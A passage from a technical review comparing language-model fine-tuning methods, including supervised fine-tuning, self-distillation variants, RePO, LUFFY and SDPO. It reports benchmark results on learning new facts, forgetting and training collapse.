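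Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, proposed a method between SFT and SDFT, which they call gold-conditioned distillation. The student doesn't write anything during training. Instead, both copies predict each next token of the supplied response $y^*$, given its earlier tokens. The teacher also has the full response in its prompt, with an instruction to repeat it. The loss is

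$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, y^*_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big).$$

The only change from SFT is the target at each position. For the first token of the answer about the train, SFT's target gives "Quarter" 100% probability. The teacher might give "Quarter" 80% and "16" most of the rest, so the student can learn the person's answer without being trained to give zero probability to "16", its own usual opening.

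The model trained with gold-conditioned distillation still ends up much closer to the SFT model than to the original model. Zhu and colleagues looked at positions where the teacher's prediction was relatively uncertain, such as a choice between "weight" and "mass". Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave the supplied token an average probability of 10% at these positions. SFT raised it to 94% and gold-conditioned distillation to 86%.

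The researchers compared the methods on four tasks that the models could already partly do (tool use and three sets of science questions) and on LiveNews, a set of questions about recent news. People wrote the LiveNews questions and short answers. Gemini 3 Flash reworded them for training, and the researchers tested the models on the originals.

| Model | Partly known tasks: SFT | SDFT | Gold-conditioned | LiveNews: SFT | SDFT | Gold-conditioned |
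|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 68.9 | 66.4 | 70.7 | 36.8 | 10.3 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.9 | 63.5 | 73.6 | 35.5 | 7.8 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.5 | 41.4 | 71.1 | 48.3 | 5.8 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 71.2 | 69.0 | 72.6 | – | – | – |

Gold-conditioned distillation was slightly better than SFT on most of these measures, but it did little to prevent forgetting. After training on tool use, its average on older benchmarks was less than one point above SFT's for every model.

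The student trained with SDFT barely learned the news. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the student's wrong answers, on which the teacher's predictions aren't much use. Suppose the developer wants to teach Mia's birthday, 9 October, and the student writes "Mia was born on 3 July". After "born on", the teacher can usefully favour "9". But after "3", nothing the teacher predicts can make the date right, and the student can't practise writing "October" after "9" until it starts writing "9". When the student trains on the supplied response instead, "9" is always in place, so it can practise "October" from the start. The teacher also had no article to draw on, unlike the teacher in Shenfeld and colleagues' test, so the two results on facts are consistent.

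The direction of the divergence matters for a similar reason. When Zhu and colleagues used the reverse divergence with gold-conditioned distillation, the smallest model's score on LiveNews fell from 38% to 11%. The reverse divergence weights updates by the student's own probabilities, which helps preserve the model's habits but also makes it slow to learn something it considers very unlikely. For example, if there are two possible tokens and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.001 while the teacher gives it 0.9, the forward divergence pushes that token's logit up by about 0.9, but the reverse divergence pushes it up by only about 0.009.

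The results for skills are harder to reconcile. On tool use, SDFT did worse than SFT for three of Zhu and colleagues' four models, and it left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worse than before training. They didn't test the 7-billion-parameter model that Shenfeld and colleagues used. Two of their models had no instruction tuning, which may have made it harder for the teacher to use the demonstration. They also used the same learning rate for every method and tried other rates for SDFT only on LiveNews, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues tuned each method separately. So SDFT seems less reliable than it did in the original results, but this comparison doesn't show that it fails for the kind of model it was first tested on.

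### Rewriting the solution before training on it

*RePO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the model read a correct solution and rewrite it in its own style. It then runs RL as usual, but if too many of the model's attempts at a problem fail, the rewritten solution replaces the worst one. LUFFY is similar but inserts the outside solution unchanged. In *Shape of Thought*, a larger model did the paraphrasing instead of the model being trained.

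In one experiment, Qwen3-8B trained on graduate-level questions with solutions from gpt-oss-120b. Its score on GPQA, a difficult science test, rose from 58.1% to 61.8% with RePO and to 59.2% with ordinary RL, but fell to 49.8% with LUFFY. In another, the same model learned from financial solutions from a DeepSeek model. Its score on one financial test rose from 30.0% to 39.5% with SFT and to 68.1% with RePO. On AIME 2024, its score fell from 75.1% to 41.7% after SFT, but only to 69.2% after RePO.

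On a set of hard mathematics problems, LUFFY collapsed to nearly zero while RePO improved. Qu and colleagues also couldn't get LUFFY to train stably on their own hard problems with human solutions. Improbable wording and steps seem a more likely cause of the collapse than the mismatch between the two models' vocabularies that Xia and colleagues blame, since a model can split any text into its own tokens. Xia and colleagues don't report results for ordinary RL on their hard set, so it isn't clear how much of RePO's improvement came from the rewritten solutions.

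Rewriting also doesn't make a solution fully on-policy. The model has the original solution in its prompt during rewriting, so the result can be in the model's own wording but still contain a step that the model would almost never take if given only the question.

### When the model can't use the guide

All these methods depend on how well the model can use a response it reads. On the chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points better with a 14-billion-parameter one. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at learning from examples in the prompt. Qu and colleagues similarly expect that the opening of a solution won't be enough if the model lacks knowledge that the rest requires, and that a developer may then have to make training targets from the solution.

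A developer can check for this problem before training by comparing the model's scores with and without the response in its prompt. If the response doesn't improve the scores, the model's predictions with the response in its prompt will make a poor teacher. The check is less informative if the response contains the answer, because the model can copy it.

Staying close to the model's usual responses is a disadvantage when the developer wants a large change. Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to use SDFT to turn a model that answered directly into one that wrote out its reasoning. SDFT also needed about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took about four times as long, because the student has to write a response for every question.

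### Forgetting and collapse

Self-distillation doesn't always prevent forgetting either. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared SDPO, a related method by Hübotter and colleagues, with GRPO by training a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. In SDPO, a teacher that is given feedback or other helpful context corrects the student's own responses token by token, while GRPO only scores complete responses.

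SDPO learned faster at first. With a teacher whose weights never changed, it reached 56.4% on mathematics after the first stage, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. But after all four stages, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, barely above the untrained model's 32.7%. Its tool-use score had fallen to 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the untrained model. GRPO finished above the untrained model in every category.

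A version of SDPO whose teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step did even worse, with scores near zero from the third stage onward. Wang and colleagues describe a loop in which the student picks up a flaw from the teacher, the teacher's weights move toward the student's, and the next updates reinforce the flaw at every token where it appears. Zhu and colleagues found a similar drop with gold-conditioned distillation. Accuracy on tool use fell to 16.5% when the teacher moved 20% of the way toward the student at each step, and to zero when the teacher copied the student completely.

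Freezing the teacher avoids the loop, but its predictions become outdated as the student improves. Wang and colleagues got better results by updating the teacher periodically and keeping it fixed in between. In mathematics training, this gave a score of 55.0% on AIME, compared with 34.4% with the teacher that moved 5% at every step.

These results conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' success in training on three tasks in turn, even though they tried teacher settings up to the same 5%. The two methods give their teachers different information, and the studies used different tasks, so either difference could explain the conflict. But SDPO trains on the model's own responses and still caused more forgetting than GRPO, so on-policy data alone doesn't prevent forgetting. Wang and colleagues found that SDPO changed the model's weights and responses more than GRPO did. This fits the finding in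 *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from where it started.
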